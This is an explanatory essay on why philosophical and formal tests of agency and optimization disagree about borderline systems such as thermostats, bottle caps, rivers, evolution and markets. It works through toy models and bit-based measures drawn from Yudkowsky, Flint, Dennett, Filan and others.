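# Why tests of agency disagree about thermostats, bottle caps, rivers, evolution and markets

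## Five borderline cases and what a test of agency measures

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. A person looking for a lost key is an agent, but a pebble on a beach is not. Philosophers have long wanted a principle that explains this difference, and since the 1940s engineers, mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed explicit tests, which take a description of a physical system or a record of its behaviour and return a verdict or a score. The question is still far from settled. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) considers which principles decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency, and argues that every answer depends on the observer's prior choices.

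Tests of agency mostly agree about people and pebbles. They disagree about systems that resemble agents in only some respects. Five clear examples are a thermostat, a bottle cap, a river, natural selection and the system of prices in a market.

### Why people speak of goals in these cases

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and the temperature recovers. Saying that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees is natural, and it is useful because it lets people predict what the heater will do next. Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that real thermostats also contain an explicit setting for the target temperature, so anyone can read the supposed goal off the dial.

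The bottle cap example comes from a conversation between Abram Demski and Daniel Filan, two researchers interested in how to recognise optimization in a computer program. Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) argues against definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. Water evaporates or spills from a bottle without a cap, so by such a definition the cap optimizes for water in the bottle. Filan sees the cap as only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in. He concedes that the example is not decisive, since "rigid object of a certain shape" is also the simplest description of a cap, and adds a harder one. A liver is complicated, and its owner would earn nothing without it, but it would be odd to call the liver a maximizer of bank balances.

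A river can seem to pursue a goal even though nobody designed it. Rain that falls anywhere in a valley ends up at the same outlet, and water that meets a boulder goes round it. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes an electrician who said that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground" but can be tricked into a second-best path. The electrician advised protecting a water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path. Talk of wanting was therefore somewhat useful in practice, even though nobody supposes that a lightning bolt wants anything. The essay *Defining optimization* classes such cases as "boring optimization" because most definitions count a system that settles into a stable end state, while people usually reserve the word for surprising or impressive results.

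Natural selection is easy to describe in terms of goals because its products look like solutions to problems. To a first approximation, it favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success at passing on genes, including the copies that relatives carry. It can also feel like an opponent. *I used to define "agent" as "both a searcher and a controller"* gives the example of someone trying to wipe out a mutating virus while evolution, in the short term, steers the world towards states in which the virus still exists.

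Unlike the other four cases, the price system has many parts that are agents by almost any standard. A firm, for example, sets its price to maximize profit. *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization*, from the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, says microeconomics assumes that individuals and corporations each optimize their own satisfaction, often in conflict with one another. Economists use that assumption to model the outcome for the whole. The claim that the market itself has a goal needs a further argument, because a group of people with goals may have no goal as a group.

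### Feedback and the intentional stance

The first modern attempt to make goal language respectable came from engineering and did not rely on belief or desire. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) began with a definition they admitted was vague, that purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They made it precise by requiring negative feedback, in which the distance between a system's present state and its goal state controls what the system does next. A clock fails this standard because its hands move in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. A gun also fails because, although people use it for purposes, nothing in how it works depends on hitting a target. A target-seeking torpedo passes. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an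 anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The predictor was not a success, but the idea that came out of it became central to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms.

Dennett starts from prediction instead. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a system will do from what it is made of, what is acting on it and the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when judging what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the system will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need physics if the clock were full of liquid helium. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent,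 works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett had introduced the idea a decade earlier, in *Intentional Systems* (1971). The 1981 essay defends the stronger claim that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. One objection is that the strategy works on everything. If we say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there, we will always be right to predict that it stays put. Dennett replies that this prediction is worthless, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The intentional stance is justified only if it yields predictions that the observer did not already have.

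That reply seems to make agency depend on the observer's ignorance. To press this objection, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who can compute the path of every particle on Wall Street and so don't need to mention anyone's beliefs. Dennett answers that they would still miss something real. A broker orders 500 shares with one particular set of finger movements and sounds, but countless others would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Only a description in terms of what the broker wants groups them together. So observers are free to choose a stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. This answer works better for brokers than for thermostats, because the Martians would miss much less by describing a thermostat only in terms of its particles.

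Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires. Even these have little content. The same mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. If engineers gave it eyes that could pick out shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel, each addition would make the mechanism harder to put to any other use, and its internal states would become more definitely about room temperature. Dennett sees "no magic moment" on the way from the bare device to a system that really represents the world. The thermostat is a good place to start because it has little beyond a state it registers, a response, and a condition that connects the two. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) write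 in *Agents and Devices* that Dennett regarded it as the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance, which in their view makes it a borderline case between two descriptions.

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who mostly agrees with Dennett, thought this too generous. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett compares the statement that a thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees with the statement that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. Both cover the same events, but the second doesn't mention a goal. When a single mechanical account matches the goal account like this, Bennett rejects the goal account as false. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett argues that a hungry animal is different because it seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Bennett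 and Dennett agree about how a thermostat works but disagree about whether an equally short description without goals undermines the goal description.

### Optimizers, agents and three kinds of evidence

Several of the formal tests are designed to detect optimizers, which need not be agents. Most of this literature uses "optimizer" loosely, to mean anything that brings about outcomes that rank unusually high on some scale. Abel and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on the definition of agency, list four conditions for an agent: it has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adjusts its actions in light of that goal. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint classes a tree that grows to its full height as an optimizer but not a goal-directed agent, and a robot with the goal of moving a ball to a particular spot as both.

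The word "optimizer" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process, in Demski's terms, tries many options, gets feedback on each and keeps the best, as a search algorithm does. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, has only one path through the world and must correct its course along the way. One kind often contains the other. A chess program, for example, controls the course of a game by searching through possible moves. To Demski, controllers seem to start looking like agents even before they contain any search.

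Tests of agency also differ in the evidence they use. Some examine outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks where the world ended up and how improbable a result at least that good would have been without optimization. Other tests examine behaviour, meaning how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, sometimes including what the outputs would be if circumstances changed. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately used this method, which they called "behavioristic", and valued it because it applied equally to machines and living organisms. They contrasted it with a "functional" method, which studies a thing's internal organization.

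A third group of tests examines how a system works internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts something as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper borrows the bottle cap as an example of something that has been optimized but is not an optimizer, because it was the designer who searched through possible ways to hold water in a bottle. Filan wants a test of this kind because it would let a programmer find out whether an algorithm optimizes before running it.

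*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows how much the choice of evidence matters. A rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It would score very well on a test based only on the outcome, because it stops the water about as well as anything could. But the rock does not respond if someone fits a wider pipe, and there is only rock inside it.

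### Three toy models

Numbers make the comparison between tests sharper, and three of the cases shrink easily to a size at which anyone can count every state.

THERMOSTAT is a room with 16 possible temperatures, numbered 1 to 16. At each step, the heater is on if the temperature is below the setpoint and off otherwise. The room warms by one when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. With a setpoint of 9, a room that starts at 3 warms to 9 and then alternates between 8 and 9, and a room that starts at 16 cools to 9 and then does the same. From every starting temperature, the room reaches this band of two temperatures and stays there.

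CAP describes the bottle as Flint does, with a configuration recording which water is inside and which is outside. If the water is divided into ten parcels and the bottle has no cap, each parcel is as likely to be inside as outside, independently of the others, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely arrangements. With the cap on a full bottle, all ten parcels are inside. The cap only blocks the neck and cannot move a parcel.

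RIVER is a row of cells, numbered 1 to 16, that slopes down to an outlet at cell 1. A body of water in any other cell could in principle move one cell left or right, but it always moves downhill towards cell 1, where it stops. The longest journey takes 15 steps.

The states of evolution and markets are harder to count, because someone must first decide what the system includes. For evolution, that could be genes, organisms or whole populations, and for markets, it could be traders, firms or the entire exchange.

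### Bits

Many of the tests report their results in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Three such answers can identify one item among eight, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The logarithm to base 2 of 8, written log₂ 8, is 3 because multiplying three 2s together gives 8.

The same scale measures improbability. An event of probability p carries

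bits = log₂(1/p) = −log₂ p.

An event with probability p gives log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads gives 1 bit, a one-in-eight event gives 3, and a one-in-a-million event gives about 20. Yudkowsky's measure scores an outcome this way, taking p to be the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of the second-best outcome out of eight. Two outcomes are at least that good, so p is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits.

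Logarithms are convenient because they let us add bits instead of multiplying the probabilities of independent events. If two independent events each have a probability of 1/8, the probability of both happening is 1/64, and 3 bits plus 3 bits make 6. Bits can also be used to compare predictions. If one theory gave the observed behaviour a probability of 1/2 and a rival gave it 1/8, the first assigned four times the probability, so it leads by log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

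Every such figure depends on a baseline, the distribution of outcomes or behaviour against which a test compares the system. For CAP, the obvious baseline is the uncapped bottle. The models for THERMOSTAT and RIVER each list 16 states but don't specify how likely each state would be without the heater or the slope.

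## Optimization power: how improbable is the outcome?

The simplest baseline treats every possible outcome as equally likely, and Yudkowsky started there in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The measure needs a list of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them from worst to best. Given both, the score is

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

For THERMOSTAT, a ranking based on the dial puts the two temperatures around the setpoint joint first. The room ends up at one of them, so 2 of the 16 outcomes are at least as good as the actual one, and the score is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If cell 1, where the water ends up, ranks first for RIVER, only 1 of the 16 outcomes is at least as good, and the score is 4 bits. For CAP, the natural ranking counts the parcels inside the bottle. Only one of the 1,024 arrangements has all ten inside, so the score is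 10 bits. If one parcel had escaped, 11 arrangements would be at least as good, and the score would be about 6.5 bits.

So the cap, which only blocks a hole, scores 7 bits more than the thermostat, which means its outcome is 128 times as improbable. Part of this difference comes from how the model divides up the water, since a bottle of twenty parcels would score 20 bits with the same cap. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the score mostly reflects the number of possible outcomes. Another compared a climber on a single hill with one that finds the highest of many peaks in an equally large landscape. Both reach the top and get the same score, although the second had the harder search. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which the measure isn't meant to capture. A problem that is easy for one kind of search may be too hard for another.

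The ranking can also be chosen after the fact to fit the outcome. Suppose someone tosses a coin 30 times and then announces that a hidden mind wanted exactly that string of heads and tails. There are 2³⁰ possible strings, so the mind would be credited with 30 bits whatever the result. Yudkowsky therefore requires that a description of what a mind wants, and of how powerful it is, shorten the total description of what happens. Naming an arbitrary string of 30 tosses takes 30 bits, so calling the string a goal saves nothing. Naming the river's outlet takes 4 bits and also lets us predict where each later body of water will end up, so it can shorten the total description.

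### What would have happened otherwise

Yudkowsky also describes the measure as the improbability of an event "in the absence of optimization", which need not mean that all outcomes are equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces the count with a default distribution p, which may describe what would happen if nobody acted or if someone took a default action. The score of an outcome x becomes

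optimization power of x = −log₂(total default probability of outcomes at least as good as x).

In a discussion of the post, one participant gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its owner gives the room a 1/2048 probability of being tidy without the robot, so tidying it counts as 11 bits of optimization.

With this formula, RIVER no longer has a single score, because the score depends on the baseline. Water that starts in cell 9 is eight steps from the outlet in cell 1. On flat ground, with a coin toss deciding whether each step goes left or right, it would have 1 chance in 256 of reaching the outlet in eight steps, so its arrival scores 8 bits against that baseline. An observer who takes gravity and the terrain as given expects the water to arrive with probability 1, so the same water in the same valley scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

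The cap's score is just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. Suppose the open bottle would have stood upright on a shelf all afternoon, and each parcel would have had a 90% chance of staying inside. The chance of all ten staying is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the cap scores only 1.5 bits. If the baseline includes the cap, its score is zero, as the slope's was when the baseline included the terrain.

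The thermostat's score depends heavily on what replaces it. If the heater switches on and off at random, and the room can't go below 1 or above 16, the temperature spends equal time at all 16 levels in the long run, and the working thermostat still scores 3 bits. If the heater never comes on, the room cools to 1 and stays there, so the target band has a default probability of zero and the thermostat's score is infinite. When the baselines are a heater that never comes on for the thermostat, flat ground for the river and a bottle on the shelf for the cap, the original order is reversed, with the thermostat first, then the river, then the cap.

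In *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, Altair (2012) wrote that the hard part is deciding whether the matter that makes up the optimizer is absent from the imagined world or present but inactive, and what counts as doing nothing. A commenter suggested keeping the optimizer in place but replacing its output with random noise. For a computer connected to the world by a single cable, every possible signal down the cable would be equally likely. This separates optimization from physical strength, because a paralysed person would not score lower for being unable to raise an arm. Altair answered that forest fires and car factories have no clear output channel to randomize. Random output is also a strange way to define doing nothing, since a car with random controls lurches about and hits things instead of staying still as it would without a driver.

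A more fundamental complaint is that these scores depend on what the observer knows. Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, worried that learning more about an agent's inner workings would make its results count as less optimized, and that a programmer who wrote an optimization algorithm would stop it from counting as one. The reply was that the measure is how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present. The robot's owner may be sure that it will tidy the room but still gives it 11 bits, because the score depends on how likely the owner thinks a tidy room would be without the robot. The case without the robot can also be tested rather than imagined, by starting with the same mess and leaving the robot out.

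That works for a robot because it is obvious what to leave out of the room, but Demski objects that it often isn't obvious. Yudkowsky described a friend driving him to an airport. He couldn't predict the friend's turns, but he could easily predict that they would arrive. To say how improbable the arrival was, an observer must forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport and keep every other belief unchanged. To do that, the observer needs some way to tell which part of the world is the agent. Demski therefore thinks the measure can check agents that an observer has already located, but doubts that it can find them. The river example supports this, since the river's score depended on whether the observer removed the slope.

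### Ranks and amounts

Another weakness is that the measure uses only ranks. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The zero and unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the score shouldn't depend on either. The proposed formula measures each outcome's utility from that of the worst outcome. The score is minus the logarithm of the fraction of the utility expected by default that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached.

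The formula is fragile because an outcome that never happens can change its scores. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The best outcome supplies two thirds of the expected utility, so reaching it scores 0.58 bits. Adding an outcome that never happens, with a utility of −1,000, raises that score to 1.58 bits. The post rejects the formula because of this sensitivity, but wrongly states that the imaginary outcome lowers scores. Under the post's own formula, it raises them towards Yudkowsky's figure.

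The same two writers then asked what any acceptable measure would have to look like. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, list six formal conditions. The score should vary continuously, ignore the unit of utility and ignore its zero point. It should be zero when an action leaves expected utility where it was by default, and it should be higher for actions with higher expected utility. Finally, if someone picks between two actions at random, the score should be the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by their probabilities. They prove that a measure meets all six only if it is expected utility itself with a new zero and unit, for example

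(expected utility after acting − expected utility by default) ÷ (a fixed difference in utility).

This fails a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and reveal something that expected utility does not. They treat the proof as fairly strong evidence against finding a measure that meets all seven conditions, but allow that a cleverer choice of unit might work.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six conditions. *Optimisation Measures* illustrates one failure with three equally likely outcomes that have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the worst or the best. The safe action has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but it scores only 0.58 bits, while the gamble scores an average of 0.79. A commenter doubted that this was a fault, seeing no reason why getting away with an armed robbery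 should take less optimization than a menial job just because it may pay less. One reply was that people may want to give credit only for useful optimization.

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition. Garrabrant's score starts with how far an action shifts the probabilities of outcomes from the default, using a standard measure of the divergence between two distributions. It then counts only the smallest shift that would have produced a result at least as good, so changes that don't improve the result add nothing. This formula doesn't help with the toy models. It gives an infinite score to any system that is certain to reach a top-ranked outcome when the baseline allowed worse ones, so all three systems score infinity when the baseline treats every state as equally likely. The river's score still falls to zero once the baseline includes the slope.

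*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a variant in which optimization power is an input. With four possible states, an optimizer with a power of 0 leaves their initial probabilities unchanged. At a power of 1, the two better states become more likely, and at 10 only the best one does. This avoids the problem of scoring an outcome, but someone must still supply the initial probabilities.

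### Lids and livers

Filan's objection to definitions that compare a system with its absence, or with random behaviour, applies to these scores. Filan had in mind results like the lid's score of 10 bits when compared with the uncapped bottle.

The number of bits alone doesn't show that an optimizer is at work. Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimization process, but a commenter pointed out that this depends on what a real optimizer would have done. If any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening by default.

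Yudkowsky had a reply to the bottle cap objection a decade before Filan raised it. He held that a high score isn't enough to justify talk of optimization, which is warranted only if no better description makes it unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to say that it wants to, because "the coin always comes up heads" covers everything. Orseau and colleagues later turned this comparison between descriptions into a formal test. Yudkowsky thinks the language of optimization is worth using when we can disturb a system enough that we can't predict its intermediate steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

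This condition rules out the lid, but it also rules out the other two toy models. "Water moves one cell to the left" predicts every step of the river, and "the heater is on below 9" does the same for the thermostat. *Optimization* (2026), a reference entry that Yudkowsky revised, makes a similar distinction between a ball rolling down a mountain and the chess program Stockfish. The best way to predict where the ball will stop is to follow the local slope until the ball falls into a pit. Assuming it seeks the quickest way to the bottom gives the wrong answer. A win by Stockfish is far easier to predict than its next move. Real rivers are like the ball, since water fills hollows and stays there as lakes.

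Filan accepts that the condition excludes the lid but is uneasy about it. Some systems fall short of the best result in complicated ways that are easy to predict from their source code, and Filan thinks they should still count as optimizers. The condition also fails in the case Filan cares about most, where a programmer has the code and can work out mechanically what it will do, so there is always a description that avoids talk of goals. Yudkowsky agrees that the criterion depends on what the observer knows and calls it "epistemic". A sufficiently powerful mind could treat a human brain as a machine with moving parts and never mention what the person wants. Filan objects to this dependence and wants "optimizer" to describe how a system works, which would not change when somebody reads the code.

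One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* concluded that playing checkers must require no optimization, because programmers had recently built a program that plays provably correct checkers "as deterministically as water running downhill". Another replied that having a solution doesn't mean that producing it took no optimization. This seems right, but it attributes the optimization to the process that found the solution rather than to the program that plays.

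The liver is a harder case because it has no short mechanical description. Filan's income depends on it, and Filan says that if the rest of the body stays the same, the liver could do hardly anything to make the bank balance much higher. The liver therefore looks nearly optimal for raising Filan's bank balance, a goal nobody would attribute to it. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver breaks down waste products, makes proteins and helps with digestion, even though this description is less precise about what the liver does. If so, precision alone can't decide which description is right.

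Commenters suggested that the liver affects the bank balance only through health, so it should be called an optimizer of health instead. But the same reasoning can be repeated, moving from health to proteins to individual chemical reactions, until the liver is an optimizer of exactly the effects it has. The definition needs a penalty for complicated goals so that this reasoning stops at a sensible point, and how complicated a goal seems depends on the concepts available. A doctor may find the chemical description simple and prefer it to the one about health.

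Another commenter proposed keeping the original test but changing what it identifies. If something is much more plentiful than it would be without a certain system, then that system results from an optimizer of that thing, though it need not be one itself. This works for the lid, because its designer wanted to keep water in bottles. Yudkowsky had already allowed for such objects, noting that a Toyota Corolla can count as optimized because it is useful, even if people value the car little for its own sake.

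Filan replied that the repair fails in other cases. There would be no Holiday Inns without the earth's crust, so the repair would count the crust as downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter then added that the optimizer must be among the causes of the system, which excludes the crust because no hotel company made it. The liver is still a problem. Evolution produced it, and evolution favours organisms that reproduce, which is a large part of why Filan is alive to earn money, but evolution was not optimizing bank balances. In the river example, less water would reach the outlet if the valley floor were flat, so the original repair counts the slope as downstream of an optimizer of water at the outlet. The causal condition corrects this only for someone who already knows that nothing in the valley's history was such an optimizer, which is what the test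 was supposed to find out.

### Optimizers that make no difference

The lid and the liver make a difference without being optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adds the opposite case, an optimizer whose absence would make the outcome no worse. The idea comes from Frankfurt cases, which philosophers use to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible only if they could have done otherwise. In one such case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. The chip never activates, and she seems responsible even though Bob would have been shot anyway.

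In Filan's version, a good Go player considers possible moves and chooses the ones most likely to win. Shin Jinseo, one of the best players in the world, stands unnoticed behind the player and will take over if the player collapses or starts making terrible moves. If the player vanished, that side would be more likely to win. A definition based on absence or random replacement therefore doesn't count the player as optimizing to win, and may even imply that the player is optimizing to lose. If Shin would win 99% of the time, a win by the original player counts as about 0.01 bits of optimization. If the alternative were random moves that win one game in a thousand, the same moves by the player would count as about 10 bits.

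The same problem arises without minds or secrets. If the room has a second thermostat, set to the same temperature, that takes over when the first one fails, the room still reaches its band after either is removed, so each scores zero bits. If both are removed, the heater switches at random, so the pair scores the original 3 bits. *Optimizer*, an entry in the same research wiki as *Defining optimization*, runs into a related difficulty. It suggests attributing optimization to a region of a system if changing only that region makes the optimization disappear, but concedes that there could be systems where the optimization survives a change to any single part and disappears only when several parts are changed together.

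One reply to Filan is that the verdict about the Go player may be correct. If the player's only goal were for that side to win, playing on instead of letting Shin play would be a mistake. Most people in that position would rather win by themselves or enjoy the game, and the player is optimizing well for those goals. The respondent admits that this approach could make anyone a perfect optimizer of whatever they happen to do, and so requires the goals to be simple. The approach also has trouble with mistakes. Suppose someone who likes paintings regularly presses a button because she has been given excellent evidence that it creates them, when it actually destroys them. Judged by results, she wants to destroy paintings. To avoid that conclusion, the respondent would calculate the probabilities from the agent's own beliefs. The baseline would then exclude Shin, because the player doesn't know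 he is there. That might work for a person, but a bottle cap has no beliefs to base the probabilities on.

Filan thinks Flint's definition does better here because it is based on where the whole system ends up instead of what one part adds. The player would count as optimizing to win under that definition, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

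## Attractor basins: does the system return to the same end state?

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system that includes both the optimizer and what it acts on. From any starting state in a large set, called the basin of attraction, such a system tends to end up in a smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Applying this test doesn't require imagining a world without the optimizer.

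One example is a team of builders in a closed chamber with food, timber and a blueprint. They build the same house from almost any starting arrangement of the timber, and if someone knocks down a wall at night, they rebuild it the next day. But if someone scrambles the chamber's contents so thoroughly that no builder survives, the system has left the basin and no house appears. Yudkowsky's measure scores the outcome of a single run, whereas Flint's verdict depends on many possible runs, including ones in which someone interferes.

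### A program that recovers from interference

Flint's main example is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It does this by looking for the lowest point of the function

f(x) = (x² − 2)²,

which is zero when x² = 2 and positive everywhere else. The program starts with an estimate, works out the slope of the function there, which is 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the estimate. If the estimate is 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program repeats this step until the slope is almost zero, by which time the estimate is about 1.41421.

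Now suppose someone changes the stored estimate to 10 while the program is running. In most programs, overwriting an important variable halfway through causes a crash or a wrong answer. Here the interference changes every later step but not the result. The estimate falls to about 6.1 and then 5.2 in the next two steps, and it keeps falling until it reaches 1.41421 again.

Flint takes the basin to be every number that the variable can hold, which is too broad. A starting estimate of −1 leads to the negative square root. An estimate of exactly 0 never moves, because the function is flat there. An estimate of 100 becomes about −3,900 after one step and then keeps moving away from the answer. The program still passes, because the basin only has to be larger than the target. The basin's size depends on details such as the size of the steps. The program is also robust only to changes in the estimate,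 and changing its code at random would probably break it.

### Running the test on the toy models

THERMOSTAT passes because all 16 starting temperatures lead to the same band of two. If someone warms the room from 9 to 14, it returns to the band in five steps. RIVER passes too, because water from all 16 cells ends up in cell 1. If someone carries the water back up to cell 12, it returns to cell 1 in 11 steps.

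CAP fails this test. Flint treats its basin and its target as the same set, the arrangements in which all the water is inside the bottle, so nothing moves from a larger set into a smaller one. Flint compares the capped bottle to a rock on a beach, which stays in one piece but doesn't assemble itself from scattered molecules. Likewise, if someone takes a parcel of water out and puts the cap back on, that parcel stays outside.

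In a discussion of the essay, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target relative to the basin. In bits, this gives log₂(16/2) = 3 for the thermostat, log₂(16/1) = 4 for the river and log₂ 1 = 0 for the cap. The thermostat and river scores match Yudkowsky's when every outcome is equally likely, but the cap's score falls from 10 bits to 0. The cap scored 10 bits because a full bottle was compared with 1,023 other arrangements. Flint's measure excludes those arrangements because it counts only starting states from which the system reaches the target, and the cap could not have turned any of them into a full bottle.

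One commenter objected that Flint had determined the result by choosing such a small basin, and proposed starting from every arrangement of the water, inside or outside the bottle. The ordinary cap still fails, because water outside stays there. But the commenter also imagined a cap that lets water molecules pass only into the bottle. In a sealed room, each molecule outside would eventually hit the cap and get trapped inside, so all 1,024 arrangements would lead to the same one, and this cap would pass with 10 bits. It would need a source of power, because creating order without one would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

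In *Selection vs Control*, Demski also separates the bottle cap from the thermostat, but by their parts. The cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators, while the thermostat has both, along with a policy of correcting whatever its sensor registers as wrong. A river has no sensors either, so Demski's criterion groups it with the cap, whereas Flint's groups it with the thermostat.

### Billiard balls and satellites

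Flint gives two examples of moving systems that fail this test. Balls bouncing around a billiard table eventually stop, but if someone moves one of them a few inches while they are still rolling, they stop in different places. A satellite that gets a small push goes into a new orbit and does not return to the old one.

Both verdicts depend on which end states the observer has in mind. For Flint, a tree that loses a branch can grow into a different shape and still reach the target set, because that set contains full-sized trees of many shapes. By the same reasoning, the target set for the billiard table could be every arrangement in which the balls are at rest. The balls always end up in that set, wherever someone moves them, and it is tiny compared with all the ways they could be moving.

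The satellite is no clearer, because air resistance can be either part of the mechanism or a disturbance. The commenter who proposed the one-way cap pointed out that air resistance gradually brings a satellite down, so it reliably ends up as scorched junk on the ground. If it has rockets to correct its course, it instead returns to its orbit despite the air resistance. Later in the same essay, Flint uses a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into and that can serve as its target. THERMOSTAT is a better example, because the room returns to alternating between 8 and 9 from any other temperature. Prices that cycle indefinitely might also qualify.

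Even a bottle cap passes if the observer picks its shape as the target, because it springs back after a gentle squeeze. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar met a similar problem in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), which applies Flint's ideas to a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. They first counted an empty grid as an optimizing system, because it can absorb small clusters of live cells that soon die out. They stopped doing so when they realised that every finite pattern would qualify for the same reason. They told a commenter that a bottle cap in this world would count if it could withstand collisions with other patterns.

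### A ball in a valley, with and without a robot

Flint grades the systems that pass, first by robustness. A system is more robust if it can absorb more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from wherever someone puts it, but a barrier across the slope stops it, and it wouldn't roll at all if someone carved it into a cube. If a robot has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the barrier no longer matters, because the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint sees a continuous range of systems between the ball alone and the ball with the robot, with no point at which optimization begins.

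A river is near the lower end of this range. Water gets past obstacles better than a ball does because it can rise behind a barrier until it spills over, but it stays in any hollow deep enough to hold it. The equivalent of the robot would be a maintenance crew that cleared landslides from the channel.

The thermostat in the toy model does only a little better. If a draught cools the room by an extra degree every third step, the temperature settles between 7 and 9. If the draught cools it by an extra degree at every step, it cancels the heater and a cold room never warms up.

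A single wrong bit in the robot's memory may disable it, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. So the system with the robot is more robust to barriers but less robust to microscopic damage, and someone has to decide how much each kind of disturbance matters. One commenter argued that this decision already requires knowing which part is the optimizer. Flicking a switch is a tiny physical change, but it can shut down a powerful optimizing system.

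Flint's second grading, duality, is the extent to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. The robot and the ball divide easily, as do a thermostat and the air in a room. A tree doesn't divide easily, because the DNA that might look like the optimizing part is copied in every cell and can do nothing without the rest of the cell and the water and energy that the whole tree collects. A river is hard to grade because the valley steers the water, which suggests that the valley is the optimizing part, but the water also carves the valley over time.

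### Dials and channels

Retargetability, the last grading, is closest to the everyday idea of having a goal. It measures how easily a microscopic change can give a system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley instead of the lowest. Without the robot, no such change would generally make the ball roll somewhere else. Flint places a tree in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

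By this measure, a thermostat is much closer to the robot than to the ball. In THERMOSTAT, each setpoint from 2 to 16 produces a different band, and all 16 temperatures still lead to that band. Changing the number stored in a digital thermostat is nearly a microscopic change, though turning a dial by hand is not.

A commenter noticed that interfering with the sensor also changes the target. If the sensor reads three degrees too low, the heater stays on until the room reaches 12, as if someone had turned the dial to 12. Changing the heater hardly moves the target. If the heater warms the room by two degrees per step instead of one, the temperature cycles through 8, 10 and 9, which is a wider band in almost the same place. The commenter wondered whether an agent's goal is located at the last point in the chain of causes where interference can still change the target.

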